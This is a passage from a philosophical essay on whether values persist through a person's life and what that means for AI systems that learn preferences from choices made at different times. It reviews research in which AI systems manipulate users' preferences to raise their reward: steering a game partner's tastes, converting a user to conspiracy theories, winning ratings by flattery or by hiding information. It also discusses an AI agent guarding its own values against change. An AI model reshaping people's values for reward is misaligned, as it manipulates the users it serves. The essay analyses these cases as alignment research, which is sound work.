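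The calculation also assumes that a 7 means the same at every time. Utility scales, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, have no natural zero or unit. If police work led Aneri to give everything two points more without making her any better satisfied, we would have to take those points off. Police work would then score 3, 5 and 7, for an average of 5. Pettigrew spends a chapter on whether we can compare scores between selves. He also grants that his rule can give different results depending on how finely we describe the outcomes. For example, "being a police officer" covers days when Aneri enforces good laws and days when she enforces one she thinks immoral. He recommends describing the outcomes in enough detail to include everything she ever cares about.

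### Where could the weights come from?

In a later blog post, Pettigrew writes that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values, rather than as a single unified person. Each self might expect an equal vote, but something has to determine which selves belong to the collective. If no lasting valuer connects Aneri's moments, we need another reason to include Aneri at 40 and exclude her sister. Parfit uses this kind of challenge against the theory of self-interest, arguing that anyone who says it doesn't matter when a desire occurs has to explain why it matters whose desire it is.

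We might decide which values count by how strongly a person's successive selves are connected. Aneri will remember taking the job and carry out plans she is making now, while her sister won't. These connections don't require a separate valuer, and because they come in degrees, we could use them to give unequal weight to her values at different times. Parfit applies the same idea to punishment. In his example, a 90-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at 20. If he is only weakly connected to his younger self, he may deserve little or no punishment.

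For Aneri, though, weights of this sort would depend on what she chooses. Her values are part of her character, so a career that changes them weakens her connection to her later self. Her future satisfaction as a police officer would count for less because she had to change to feel it. But strength of connection alone can't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Discounting her satisfaction seems right if the police were going to brainwash her, but wrong if she would slowly come to see the point of discipline, as people do in many jobs.

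Supporters of the slice-in-time view may prefer to give all the weight to a person's present values, which fits Hedden's view that only her present mental states bear on what is rational for her. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Erik's pension scheme will send him to a theme park when he is 90 if he pays an extra £50 this month. He loves roller coasters now but probably won't by then. If only his present taste counts, he should pay. Presumably he won't, because he now cares about enjoying himself at 90. But he avoids a bad purchase only because he happens to have that concern. If only present values count, someone who felt nothing for his older self would have no reason to save for retirement.

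Letting the later self decide would be no better. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of an aggressive cancer at around 40. The risk will be gone if she waits three months. If she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't swap it for any other, and will be glad she didn't wait. She should obviously wait. Her later gladness doesn't justify conceiving now, because she would come to love whichever child she had.

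The weights therefore don't require a valuer that stays the same from birth to death, but they do require something that connects some moments to one another and not to other people's moments, and a reason to favour some changes over others. Averaging the scores can't provide that reason.

### The happy patient

Dementia makes the conflict harder because the patient may be unable to weigh her earlier values against her present ones. Pettigrew (2021) remarks in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that theorists of autonomy have hardly considered changing preferences, but medical ethicists have argued about one version of the problem since the 1990s.

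In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had visited. She seemed very happy. She enjoyed reading, though she jumped around in the book at random, and she kept painting much the same picture. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, while she was well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

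Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal, from critical interests, which reflect a person's convictions about what makes her life as a whole good. He thought that someone with advanced dementia can no longer form such convictions, so the ones she had earlier keep their authority. He concluded that doctors should follow her advance directive, even if she is now enjoying her life.

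Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in 1995 that doctors should focus on the patient as she is now. Margo enjoys her days and no longer understands the convictions that led her to sign. Dresser also doubted that healthy people know enough about living with dementia to make such a decision in advance.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, even if they can't grasp their lives as a whole. On her account, people who value something don't only want it but also think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and they usually have some sense that their own worth depends on living up to it. One of her examples is a patient who took pride in helping a researcher with a scientific project and dismissed the activities at his day centre as "filler". He needed help to act on his values,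 but Jaworska thinks that carers should still respect them.

Ruth's request for beef stew is a milder case. Dworkin would probably want the staff to keep serving her lentils if vegetarianism was one of her convictions about a good life. Dresser would probably let her have the stew if she enjoyed it. Jaworska would want to know what Ruth still values. If someone reminds her that the stew comes from a cow and she is ashamed of having asked, she still cares about animals, and the staff should help her act on that. If she only likes the smell, Jaworska's reason for deferring to a patient's present values doesn't apply.

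Dworkin's position only loosely matches the view that values last, and Dresser's only loosely matches the slice-in-time view. For Dworkin, the document would still have authority even if Margo's convictions no longer survived anywhere in her brain, much as a will does after a death. But his argument assumes that Margo herself has lasted, as one person whose life can go well or badly as a whole. Parfit's talk of successive selves challenges that assumption. If very little connects the woman who signed to the woman with pneumonia, the document looks more like one person's instruction to let another die.

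Dresser's view depends on more than Margo's state at a single moment. An injection hurts Margo tonight, but most of the benefit comes next week. If nothing connected her from one week to the next, the doctors would be hurting one patient to help another.

Jaworska's patients have more than momentary pleasures and pains, since pride and shame of this kind depend on dispositions that last for some time. But on her account, a value's authority doesn't depend on how long the person has held it. If Ruth came to value her friendship with a nurse only last month, the staff should respect that. If all that remained of her sixty years of vegetarianism was a habit of pushing meat to the side of her plate, Jaworska's argument would give them no reason to protect it.

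### Protecting the values one has now

Even if Ruth's present values have no authority over her later self, she may have good reason to protect them. Suppose that at 31 she wants fewer pigs to suffer over the next fifty years. If she has stopped caring about pigs by 50, she won't spend money on them, and more of them will suffer. So she has a reason now to prevent the change, perhaps by keeping up with her vegetarian friends. This reason is instrumental, because her future concern would be a means to something she wants today.

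The argument doesn't depend on whether values last, since even a brief wish can be about the next fifty years. But it gives Ruth's older self no reason to cooperate, which is why the Russian wanted a legal document as well as good intentions. His document also protects the peasants, though not his ideals. If Ruth could put a lifetime's donations into a trust today, she would have less reason to worry about what she will care about at 50.

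A commenter on Worley's 2019 post about value drift considered this the strongest argument against drift, though they put it in terms of idealised values. They thought it has little force for ordinary people, because their future values don't control the world. It has more force for an AI system with a large influence on what happens. It matters least for people whose values are common, presumably because others will go on pursuing them.

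Suppose Ruth and 9,999 other people each give £500 a year to a charity for pigs. If Ruth loses interest, the charity's income falls by 0.01%, whereas if a single donor provided all £5 million and lost interest, the charity would close. But Ruth's £500 pays for just as much straw and veterinary care however much the others give, and Parfit lists ignoring small effects among five "mistakes in moral mathematics". The commenter is right that less depends on Ruth, and this affects how much she should sacrifice to keep her values. She might have to avoid friends and books that could change her mind, including some that could correct her mistakes, and £500 a year may not be worth that.

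A very powerful agent has a stronger reason than Ruth to guard its values, because if it loses good ones, others may be unable to make up for the loss. But protecting mistaken values may do harm for a very long time, so the agent also has a stronger reason to check them first.

A better measure than influence on the world, though, is how much the thing a person values depends on them. A father has almost no influence on the distant future but a great deal on his small daughter's life. If he stopped caring about her, a stranger would be unlikely to step in, whereas another donor might step in for the pigs. He therefore has a strong instrumental reason not to become indifferent to her, even though loving one's children is a very common value. The young Russian is in a similar position, because nobody else can give his land to the peasants.

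## Can a machine learn a person's values from choices made at different times?

Pettigrew's averaging requires knowing what someone values at each time. A machine acting for Ruth would have to work that out, usually from a record of her choices. Researchers often treat choices and the values behind them as much the same thing. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in.

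### Fitting a reward function

The researchers who fitted models to the kidney choices used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is also the standard way to turn choices into a reward function. Suppose a meal-planning app repeatedly offers Ruth two recipes, one with eggs (A) and one with tofu (B). If r(A) and r(B) are their scores, and P(A) and P(B) are the chances that she picks each, then

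ln[P(A)/P(B)] = r(A) − r(B)

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both dishes changes nothing.

To fit the scores, a program starts with arbitrary ones and adjusts them until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Each time Ruth picked eggs, the program raises the score for eggs relative to tofu, by more if the current scores made that choice unlikely. It does the reverse each time she picked tofu, and the scores stop changing when these adjustments cancel out.

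Chatbot developers learn from people's choices on a large scale. They ask people which of two answers they prefer, then use these choices to train a neural network that can score any answer. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from how it wrote before. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the scoring network and trains the chatbot on the choices directly. An answer's score then depends on how much more probable it is under the adjusted chatbot than under the original. Both methods usually fit one set of parameters to all the choices, regardless of when people made them.

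Suppose Ruth picks eggs 80 times out of 100 in January and 20 times out of 100 in June. If we fit the model to January alone, eggs lead by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. If we fit it to June alone, they trail by the same amount. Over both months she picked eggs 100 times out of 200, so fitting the model to the pooled data gives a difference of ln(100/100) = 0. This would mean she is indifferent, which wasn't true in either month. If the app relied on this result in June, it would serve her eggs half the time, when she would choose them only one time in five.

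The dated record is enough to reveal the problem. With separate scores for each month, these 200 choices are about 50 million billion times as probable as they are with one set of scores. Extra parameters always improve the fit somewhat, but not by that much. But if the program ignores the dates, Ruth looks just like someone who tosses a coin before every dinner. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that, for this reason, standard methods treat changes in preference as noise.

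Even with the dates, the numbers don't explain the change. Perhaps Ruth began to care about hens in the spring. Perhaps her brother, who can't stand tofu, was staying with her in January. Or perhaps she had hardly ever eaten tofu and was still finding out whether she liked it.

### Four repairs

If Ruth's preferences have changed, the obvious fix is to give recent choices more weight. Son and colleagues propose a method for this called non-stationary direct preference optimisation. It gives a choice made at time t a weight of γ^(T − t − 1), where T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If it is July and we count in months, June's choices have full weight and January's have a weight of γ⁵. With γ at 0.5, January's choices have about 3% of the weight of June's, and the model gives eggs a 22% chance. With γ at 0.95, they still have 77% of the weight, and the chance is 46%, which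 is hardly better than pooling.

The right γ depends on how quickly preferences change. Son and colleagues' mathematical guarantee covers a simple class of models and assumes a known limit on the total change in preferences, though it allows sudden jumps within that limit. Halving the guaranteed bound on the model's losses would take sixteen times as many choices, compared with four times for standard methods that assume preferences stay fixed.

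The method was tested on Llama 2, a language model from 2023, using simulated preference changes. In one test, an automated scorer picked the better answers up to a certain date and a different scorer picked them afterwards. When the switch came late and reversed most of the choices, the new method's accuracy was as much as 20% higher than that of ordinary methods. In another test, the preferred answers to survey questions moved gradually from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The new method predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for the ordinary ones. Simply adding the date to each question hardly helped. These tests show that the method can follow a change in preferences, but not whether real people's preferences change in this way.

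For Ruth, the method requires only that her preferences in June last into July. It would do badly if they went back and forth, for example because they depended on her brother's visits.

We could instead let the reward depend on circumstances. Eggs would then lead by 1.39 when Ruth's brother is there and trail by 1.39 when he isn't, and Ruth needn't have changed. On this account, the way she responds to her circumstances is what lasts. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think such models can work for limited tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost. A system could learn a separate model for each value and weight the models differently in different settings, perhaps with the user selecting a mode. But they object that this only combines solutions to several narrow problems, so it wouldn't be enough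 for an assistant that helps with someone's whole life.

It is also unclear which circumstances to include. If we include the date, the claim that her way of responding has lasted becomes empty, as it did with Armstrong's world states.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, make the strongest assumption about persistence. In their model, what a person finds rewarding never changes, but she is still discovering what it is. In their example, a robot watches someone try different ways of organising her desk. If the robot assumes that she already likes whatever she tries most, it will learn the wrong preferences.

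They represent this as a game with several slot machines, each with a fixed average payout. In each round, the person asks for a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and the person sees the payout. The robot sees only her requests. If she knows the payouts and just makes occasional random mistakes, those mistakes tend to cancel out, so the robot can play whichever machine she has requested most often. On average, it will choose the wrong machine only a limited number of times. But if she is still learning, the same rule can make the robot choose the wrong machine forever. Suppose eggs are always worth 5 to Ruth and tofu is worth 7 on average, but her first tofu is soggy and worth only 2. She keeps asking for eggs and the robot keeps serving them, so she never eats the tofu that would have changed her mind.

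A robot that allows for learning can avoid this by occasionally serving each dish anyway, less and less often. If Ruth asks most often for whatever has been best so far, the average loss eventually falls to zero. Chan and colleagues also found that people who learn badly on their own can be easier to help. Someone who repeats a choice after every win and switches after every loss will never settle on the best machine. But if each payout is either a win or a loss, the robot can work out from her next request which one she got, so it can do as well as the best possible player.

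This repair can favour tofu in July, just as giving more weight to recent choices does, but it implies something different about January. The app should have encouraged Ruth to try good tofu in January if she would have liked it all along, but given her eggs if she really preferred them then and changed later.

Armstrong combines many momentary preferences into a single function by weighting and adding them. In June, for instance, Ruth's taste might favour eggs by 1 point and her concern for hens might favour tofu by 3, so tofu would lead by 2. The preferences need to last only as long as it takes to collect them. But January's preferences would produce a different function. To get one function for the whole year, Armstrong would have to decide how much each month counts, which is the same problem Pettigrew faces. If a machine keeps using June's function for years, it treats Ruth's preferences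 as lasting, whether or not they do.

| Repair | What it assumes will last | Dinner if her brother visits in December |
|---|---|---|
| Give recent choices more weight | Her latest preference, for a while | Tofu, unless she has changed again by then |
| Let reward depend on circumstances | How she responds to circumstances | Eggs |
| Assume she is discovering a fixed value | What she finds rewarding | Tofu, if she had learned by June that she likes it |
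| Combine momentary preferences | Nothing beyond the moment in question | Depends on her preferences in December |

### The same behaviour, different values

Waiting until December to see what Ruth eats, as suggested in the table, would rule out some versions of these explanations. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone can never determine what someone values.

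They describe a person as a pair. A reward function R represents what she wants, and a "planner" p represents how she turns her wants into actions, with all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the result, p(R). For any reward function whatever, some planner would turn it into exactly the behaviour we observe. For example, all of these fit Ruth's choices in June equally well:

- She mostly wants tofu and is fairly good at getting what she wants.
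- She mostly wants eggs and systematically does the opposite of what would get them for her.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same choices whatever the reward.

More data wouldn't help, because the proof assumes that the machine already has a complete description of what the person would do in every situation. The proof also allows the person's behaviour to depend on everything that has happened so far, so the result covers people whose choices change over time.

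Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity can't reliably distinguish Ruth's values from their exact opposite if we measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. We would normally dismiss as needlessly complicated the idea that Ruth wants eggs and always acts against her own wishes. But we can turn a sensible description of her into this perverse one by reversing both her wants and what her planner does with them, which adds only a few symbols to the program.

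They also argue that a sensible description of Ruth is probably more complicated than one in which she wants nothing. It would have to specify how strong each of her biases is, such as why an arbitrary number affects what she would pay for chocolate more than what she would pay for wine. This part of their argument is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. Ruth's behaviour is complicated too, so the shortest program that reproduces it might contain her actual aims and biases. Even then, the version with everything reversed would be nearly as short.

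The repairs divide Ruth's record between wants and planning in different ways. If her preferences changed between January and June, R changed. If she was discovering what she liked, R stayed the same and her knowledge, which is part of the planner, changed. We could also say that she wanted tofu all along but kept buying eggs out of habit. Dinner in December might rule out a model in which only her brother's visits matter, but we could always find another division that fits. In the kidney experiments, the researchers could separate moral change from noise only because they assumed a particular model of how people choose.

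Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these from observation alone. They connect this with Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People must already share many such assumptions, since they often agree that someone is being irrational. If Ruth burns her hand on a pan, her brother assumes she didn't want to. A machine learning changing preferences might need to assume that people's later choices reflect more experience, or that their main concerns change slowly. Either assumption could be reasonable, but neither can be learned from people's choices alone.

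### Learning what one wants

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish several ways preferences can change, and each could explain Ruth's switch from eggs to tofu. In adaptation, the shops near her stop selling eggs, and she eventually stops wanting them. In drift, she gradually loses interest for no particular reason. In learning, she discovers that she enjoys tofu, or that hatcheries kill male chicks. In reflection, she thinks about why she won't eat pigs and realises that the same reasons apply to hens. In volition, she decides to acquire a taste for tofu and keeps eating it until she does.

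After learning or reflection, Ruth can say that her new preference is better informed than her old one. A machine could therefore try to work out what she would want if she knew more or thought longer, and treat her June preference as a correction of her January one. The other cases are harder because the later preferences are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones, which is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call them genuine value change. Adaptation can even make a person's preferences a worse guide, as when someone living under oppression stops wanting what she can't have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that adding up the preferences of a person's momentary selves would solve the problem, partly because it ignores the practical unity that makes her one person.

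It isn't always clear whether someone has discovered a value or acquired one, as in the dispute over escamoles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves note that discovering that something is pleasant can change what a person values for its own sake.

The app's makers could test this by telling a random half of their new users about hatcheries. If those users switched to tofu and the others didn't, the information would have caused the switch. But it might have created a concern for chicks rather than revealed one, much as Carlsmith's novel creates egoists. To treat the switch as a correction, the makers would still have to assume that this was a good way for people to change their minds.

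### Looking inside the brain

Worley proposes studying the process that produces people's choices instead. In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, he argues that building an aligned AI probably requires a mathematically precise understanding of the structure of human values, though not of what each person values. He doesn't want to leave the work of finding this structure to the AI, because people would need to understand it themselves to check the AI's answer. He would look for it in valence, as in his formal model. He thinks this approach could reveal preferences that a person's choices haven't shown yet, such as what Ruth would think of meat grown from cells.

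Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, agreed that people are confused about human values but doubted that this has to be resolved first. In the comments on *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, he wrote that his friends are as confused as he is and are still more or less aligned with him. He thought AI systems that were like his friends but superintelligent would be broadly fine.

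Worley counts a system as aligned only if its aims would still fit people's values when it pursued them with great power. He thinks Shah's friends seem aligned only because they can't optimise very hard. His worry is a version of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. A small gap between what people value and what a machine has inferred may do little harm until the machine becomes very good at pursuing what it inferred. Shah asked whether it would be bad for the world if one of his friends became ten times more intelligent. Worley expected it would and compared the friend to well-meaning dictators whose power magnified their mistakes. Shah didn't share this intuition and replied that Worley was asserting the danger rather than arguing for it.

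Shah also doubted that modelling what generates a thing is easier than modelling the thing itself, since he finds humans much easier to model than evolution. Worley replied that modelling the generators is definitely harder, but he expects the easier approaches to fail. The case for his programme therefore depends on that prediction. Shah doesn't rely only on behaviour either. He judges his friends partly by what he knows about people in general. With an AI, he would want to know what its training encourages and to test how it would act in other situations while it was still relatively unintelligent.

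Armstrong and Mindermann's proof doesn't apply directly to brain measurements, because it concerns only behaviour. If a scan in January had shown that the thought of dead chicks already upset Ruth, that would be some evidence that she later acted on an existing concern. But a scan can't show that we should count valence as her values, rather than, say, a promise she intends to keep when she doesn't feel like it. That choice would also be a normative assumption. And if a scan in June showed a different response from January's, we would still have to decide which one the machine should follow.

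Charlie Steiner wants an AI that can learn human values without people first working out a precise model. He thinks that if people trusted the process, they could trust its result even if they couldn't check it. Language models have already learned a great deal about people from human writing, so we might hope that they would recognise the values behind someone's choices.

### Do language models find the value behind a choice?

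Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested this with invented users. Each user chose repeatedly between two AI assistants that differed in a "deep" value, such as avoiding harm or promoting justice, and in a "shallow" feature, such as formal or informal language. The researchers follow Frankfurt in describing deep values as things people want to want.

In the examples, the value and the feature always went together. A user might always choose a formal assistant that avoided harm over an informal one that promoted justice. After being shown 5, 20 or 40 such choices, the language model had to predict which assistant the user would choose when the pairing was reversed, so that the informal assistant avoided harm and the formal one promoted justice. The model was following the value if it predicted the informal assistant, and the style if it predicted the formal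 one.

Across about 105,000 answers, nine models followed the value only 30% of the time. Their individual rates ranged from 23% to 40%, all below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones, and showing more examples made almost no difference. Explicitly telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the surface features.

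The models usually identified the option that fitted a user's value when the researchers told them what the value was, but they had difficulty working out the value from the user's choices. In a similar check, people who had been told the value predicted the fitting option 91% of the time. That check doesn't show how often people would have worked out the value from the examples.

Not every answer based on style is a mistake, because the examples fit "this user avoids harm" and "this user likes formal language" equally well. The models had to rely on prior assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect pairing of value and style is a worst case, and that predicting from the value isn't always the reasonable choice. They tested only models available by spring 2025, without special training for the task, so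 newer models may behave differently.

The invented users' values never changed, but a machine with the same tendency could also misjudge whether a real person's values had lasted. Suppose the tofu Ruth buys for the hens' sake has always come in a green packet. If the manufacturer switches to blue and she keeps buying it, an app that had learned "Ruth likes green packets" would detect a change in her preferences. It would detect no change if she stopped caring about hens but kept buying the green packet out of habit.

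## What should a machine aim at when its actions change what people value?

If an app inferred that Ruth likes green packets when she actually cares about hens, it would misread her values without changing them. But systems that learn from people usually influence them too. If the app keeps suggesting tofu, Ruth may grow to like it, and her choices next month will partly reflect the app's suggestions.

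Carroll and colleagues show how a robot that serves whatever a person enjoys at each moment can go wrong. In their version of *Overcooked*, a game in which a person and a robot make soup together, the player wants a high score, but she also enjoys some jobs more than others, and doing a job makes her enjoy it more. Suppose that at first she enjoys only carrying plates. A soup needs three onions but only one plate, so she would have more to enjoy if she liked carrying onions. The robot can therefore do best by blocking the plates until she gives up and starts carrying onions, which she then comes to enjoy.

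A robot that serves her original tastes would get in her way for the opposite reason. If she dropped an onion into a pot as she passed, she might start to enjoy doing that and spend less time on the plates. So this robot would block her access to the onions, even when using them would raise the score.

Ruth's app could fail in the same two ways. It could lead her to want whatever is cheapest to deliver, or it could keep sending her what she wanted in January long after she had good reason to change her mind.

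### A reward function that can change

Researchers usually describe a learning machine's task as a Markov decision process. The machine finds the world in some state and takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The machine tries to get the highest total score. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

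- S, the possible states of the world outside the person.
- Θ (capital theta), the possible cognitive states of the person. A cognitive state θ includes everything that affects how she evaluates things.
- A, the actions open to the machine.
- T, a transition function, which gives the chance of each next world state and each next cognitive state, given the present ones and the machine's action.
- R_θ, a separate reward function for each cognitive state.

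The machine can change the person because T covers her cognitive state, θ, as well as the world. The model allows θ to include her hunger, mood and mistaken beliefs, because present methods of learning rewards can't reliably separate these from her values. Her reward function may therefore change just because she has eaten, even if her values haven't changed.

In the simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores the two actions differently in each state:

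| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them. If it shows him theories every day, it gets −100 on the first day, when he is still his natural self, and 100 on every later day. Over two days the total is 0, while doing nothing would score 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three days, showing him theories scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, so the system converts him.

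If the numbers seem rigged, natural Bob could score the theories at −10,000 instead, but converted Bob could then raise his own score in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer could give the system. The objectives differ mainly in which version of Bob evaluates what happens. The totals below are for ten days, starting with natural Bob.

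| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Show theories daily | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is each day | 800 | 100 |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 100 |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 100 |
| Natural-shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the system | −1,000 | 100 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is each day, but the system mustn't alter how he develops | Forbidden | 100 |
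| Myopic reward | Bob today, about today only | −100 on day one | 10 on day one |
| Privileged reward | A version of Bob that the designer picks | −1,000 or 1,000 | 100 or −1,000 |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob must find the result at least as good as inaction | Forbidden | Permitted |

Real-time and final reward both lead the system to convert Bob. Final reward is more dangerous because it ignores his earlier objections completely and rewards converting him even if the system has only one day. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can earn a good rating by flattering them or hiding information. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time are closer to real-time reward. For simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them, Carroll and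 colleagues prove that influencing the person always earns more real-time reward if the new state offers a higher average reward and the system's planning horizon is long enough.

Initial reward protects natural Bob, but if he is already a believer when the system first encounters him, it will keep him a believer and convert him again if he recovers by chance. Initial reward can also lead a machine to change people who didn't ask for it. For example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. A machine acting on this wish can make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but he scores the result at −5 because he is worried and still short of his new target. Natural-shifts reward has the same effect, since Charlie would have kept wanting two without the machine.

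A system with myopic reward gains nothing by changing Bob to raise tomorrow's score. But some harmful influence, such as clickbait, raises the score immediately. Clickbait also leaves people disillusioned with later recommendations, which a system that optimizes only today's score can't take into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of the reasons YouTube explored systems that optimize over a longer period.

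Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are too cautious. ParetoUD considers only policies that are "unambiguously desirable" (the "UD" in its name) and picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. It permits influence that every version welcomes, so it might allow a tutor. But natural Bob and converted Bob disagree about everything, so in their case it permits only inaction. The constrained objective also leaves inaction as the only choice in most of the examples.

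That leaves privileged reward, where someone decides which evaluation is right. Carroll and colleagues show why no formula can make this decision by changing the story while keeping all the numbers the same. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once it has, she is glad and wants it to nudge her again. Many people who would leave Bob alone would nudge Diana, yet an objective that works only from the scores and the transition function must treat the two cases alike.

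Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what a machine should optimise when preferences change. Designers can limit a system to what is clearly good, though it will then often do very little, or they can make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having settled the question. I think Diana's case supports them, because the numbers don't include what we know, or think we know, about her, which is that exercise will do her good and that she can stop whenever she likes.

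### Which objectives need a lasting value?

Real-time, final, initial and natural-shifts reward would all give the same totals if nothing could change Bob's reward function. The choice between them matters only when values change, which even a defender of lasting values expects to happen sometimes.

Initial reward doesn't require anything in Bob to last, even though it seems the natural choice for that defender. The machine could store his first day's scores and follow them after his old outlook had completely gone, much as Dworkin thinks doctors should follow Margo's directive. Final and myopic reward also rely on Bob's evaluations at a single time. Real-time reward needs a series of momentary evaluations, and ParetoUD adds evaluations he might have made but never did. The slice-in-time view allows for all of these evaluations.

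Natural-shifts and constrained real-time reward depend on how Bob would have developed without the machine. They therefore require facts about how each state leads to the next, not just a list of moments, but they don't require a value that stays the same throughout. Only privileged reward has an obvious place for a lasting value, and Bob doesn't have to hold that value. Designers could use his idealised values, even if he never comes to have them.

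Averaging the values of a person's different selves, as Pettigrew proposes, doesn't avoid the choice, because a machine that affects which selves come to exist also affects whose values are averaged.

The problem remains if we describe Bob as having one lasting preference, for conspiracy theories when he believes in them and against them when he doesn't. Carroll and colleagues point out that putting the cognitive state into a single reward function in this way most naturally amounts to real-time reward, so the machine still gains by converting him. Similarly, a machine that maximised the rats' enjoyment of salt could keep them permanently short of sodium.

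A lasting value protects someone from this only if it also concerns what circumstances she should be in. If the rats valued a healthy balance, the shortage would leave them worse off, however good the salt tasted. Ruth's concern for pigs is similar, because an app can't satisfy that concern by removing it.

### Serving the short term

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposes building machines that serve a person's short-term preferences rather than her ultimate values. These preferences include wanting the machine to keep her informed, leave her in control of her resources and let her correct its mistakes. Ruth's app would order this week's groceries the way she would want, without needing to know what she will value at 70. It wouldn't try to make her easier to please if she didn't want it to.

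This differs from myopic reward, under which the app tries to maximize tonight's dinner score. A person can click on every piece of clickbait and still prefer not to see any. A machine that serves that preference has a reason to leave the clickbait out, even though the clicks would score well under myopic reward.

The proposal fits the slice-in-time view, because a person can have a preference now about keeping their options open next year. But it depends on people having the right preferences about influence at the time. Converted Bob wants more conspiracy theories every day, so a machine serving his short-term preferences might never help him out of them. Ruth may have no preference about an influence she hasn't noticed. Christiano could appeal to what Bob and Ruth would want on reflection, but he would then have to say what kind of reflection counts, the difficulty Carlsmith raised about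 idealised values.

### When is a change legitimate?

Nora Ammann argues in *1. Premise one* (2023) that human values are malleable. A person may replace a value, as when a meat-eater comes to think that animals matter morally, or add one, as when someone who values courage comes to value compassion too. People may also refine a value. Someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things may decide that it also rules out misleading people without lying.

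Ammann counts changes in values as real only if they could have gone another way. She imagines a child who hates all violence. The child might become a pacifist or come to believe that the state needs a monopoly on force to keep the peace. If the child's early feelings fit both outcomes and later experience determines which one occurs, saying that one of the adult values was there all along explains nothing.

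Her main argument is that people have limited minds and meet situations they have never represented to themselves. They can't already have an evaluation of something they can't represent, she reasons, so forming one must change their values. This doesn't always follow, because an existing disposition can settle the evaluation in advance, as it did for the rats that had never been short of salt. The argument works better for cases like the child's, where the disposition leaves several evaluations open.

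Since people's values will change regardless, a machine can do harm by changing them in the wrong way or by preventing a change that should have happened. Ammann distinguishes legitimate changes from illegitimate ones by how they come about, not by what the person ends up valuing. For example, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that worships it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Daniel directs the process and could stop at any time, while Elsa has largely lost that ability.

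Finley's case is harder. A recommender system shows Finley one jazz video after another, and within weeks Finley is going to concerts and reading books about jazz. Nobody forced this on Finley, but Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz either, and the company may have designed the system to hold people's attention rather than broaden their tastes.

Control over the process can't be the whole test. A reader pointed out that antidepressants may change what a person values by acting directly on her brain, and most people accept this if she chooses to take them, even though she may not know all the effects in advance. Another reader compared some good changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann accepts that her standard would rule out some changes that people would later be glad of, such as pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful. She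 thinks the caution is justified because the alternatives could be much worse.

Someone who believes only in momentary evaluations can make the same distinction, but, as with Ruth's marathon, they have to consider how each moment led to the next. Suppose Daniel and Elsa end up with exactly the same feelings about jazz. We can't tell from those feelings alone which of them came to love it legitimately. We also need to know how the feelings developed, and we can take that into account without accepting a value that lasts.

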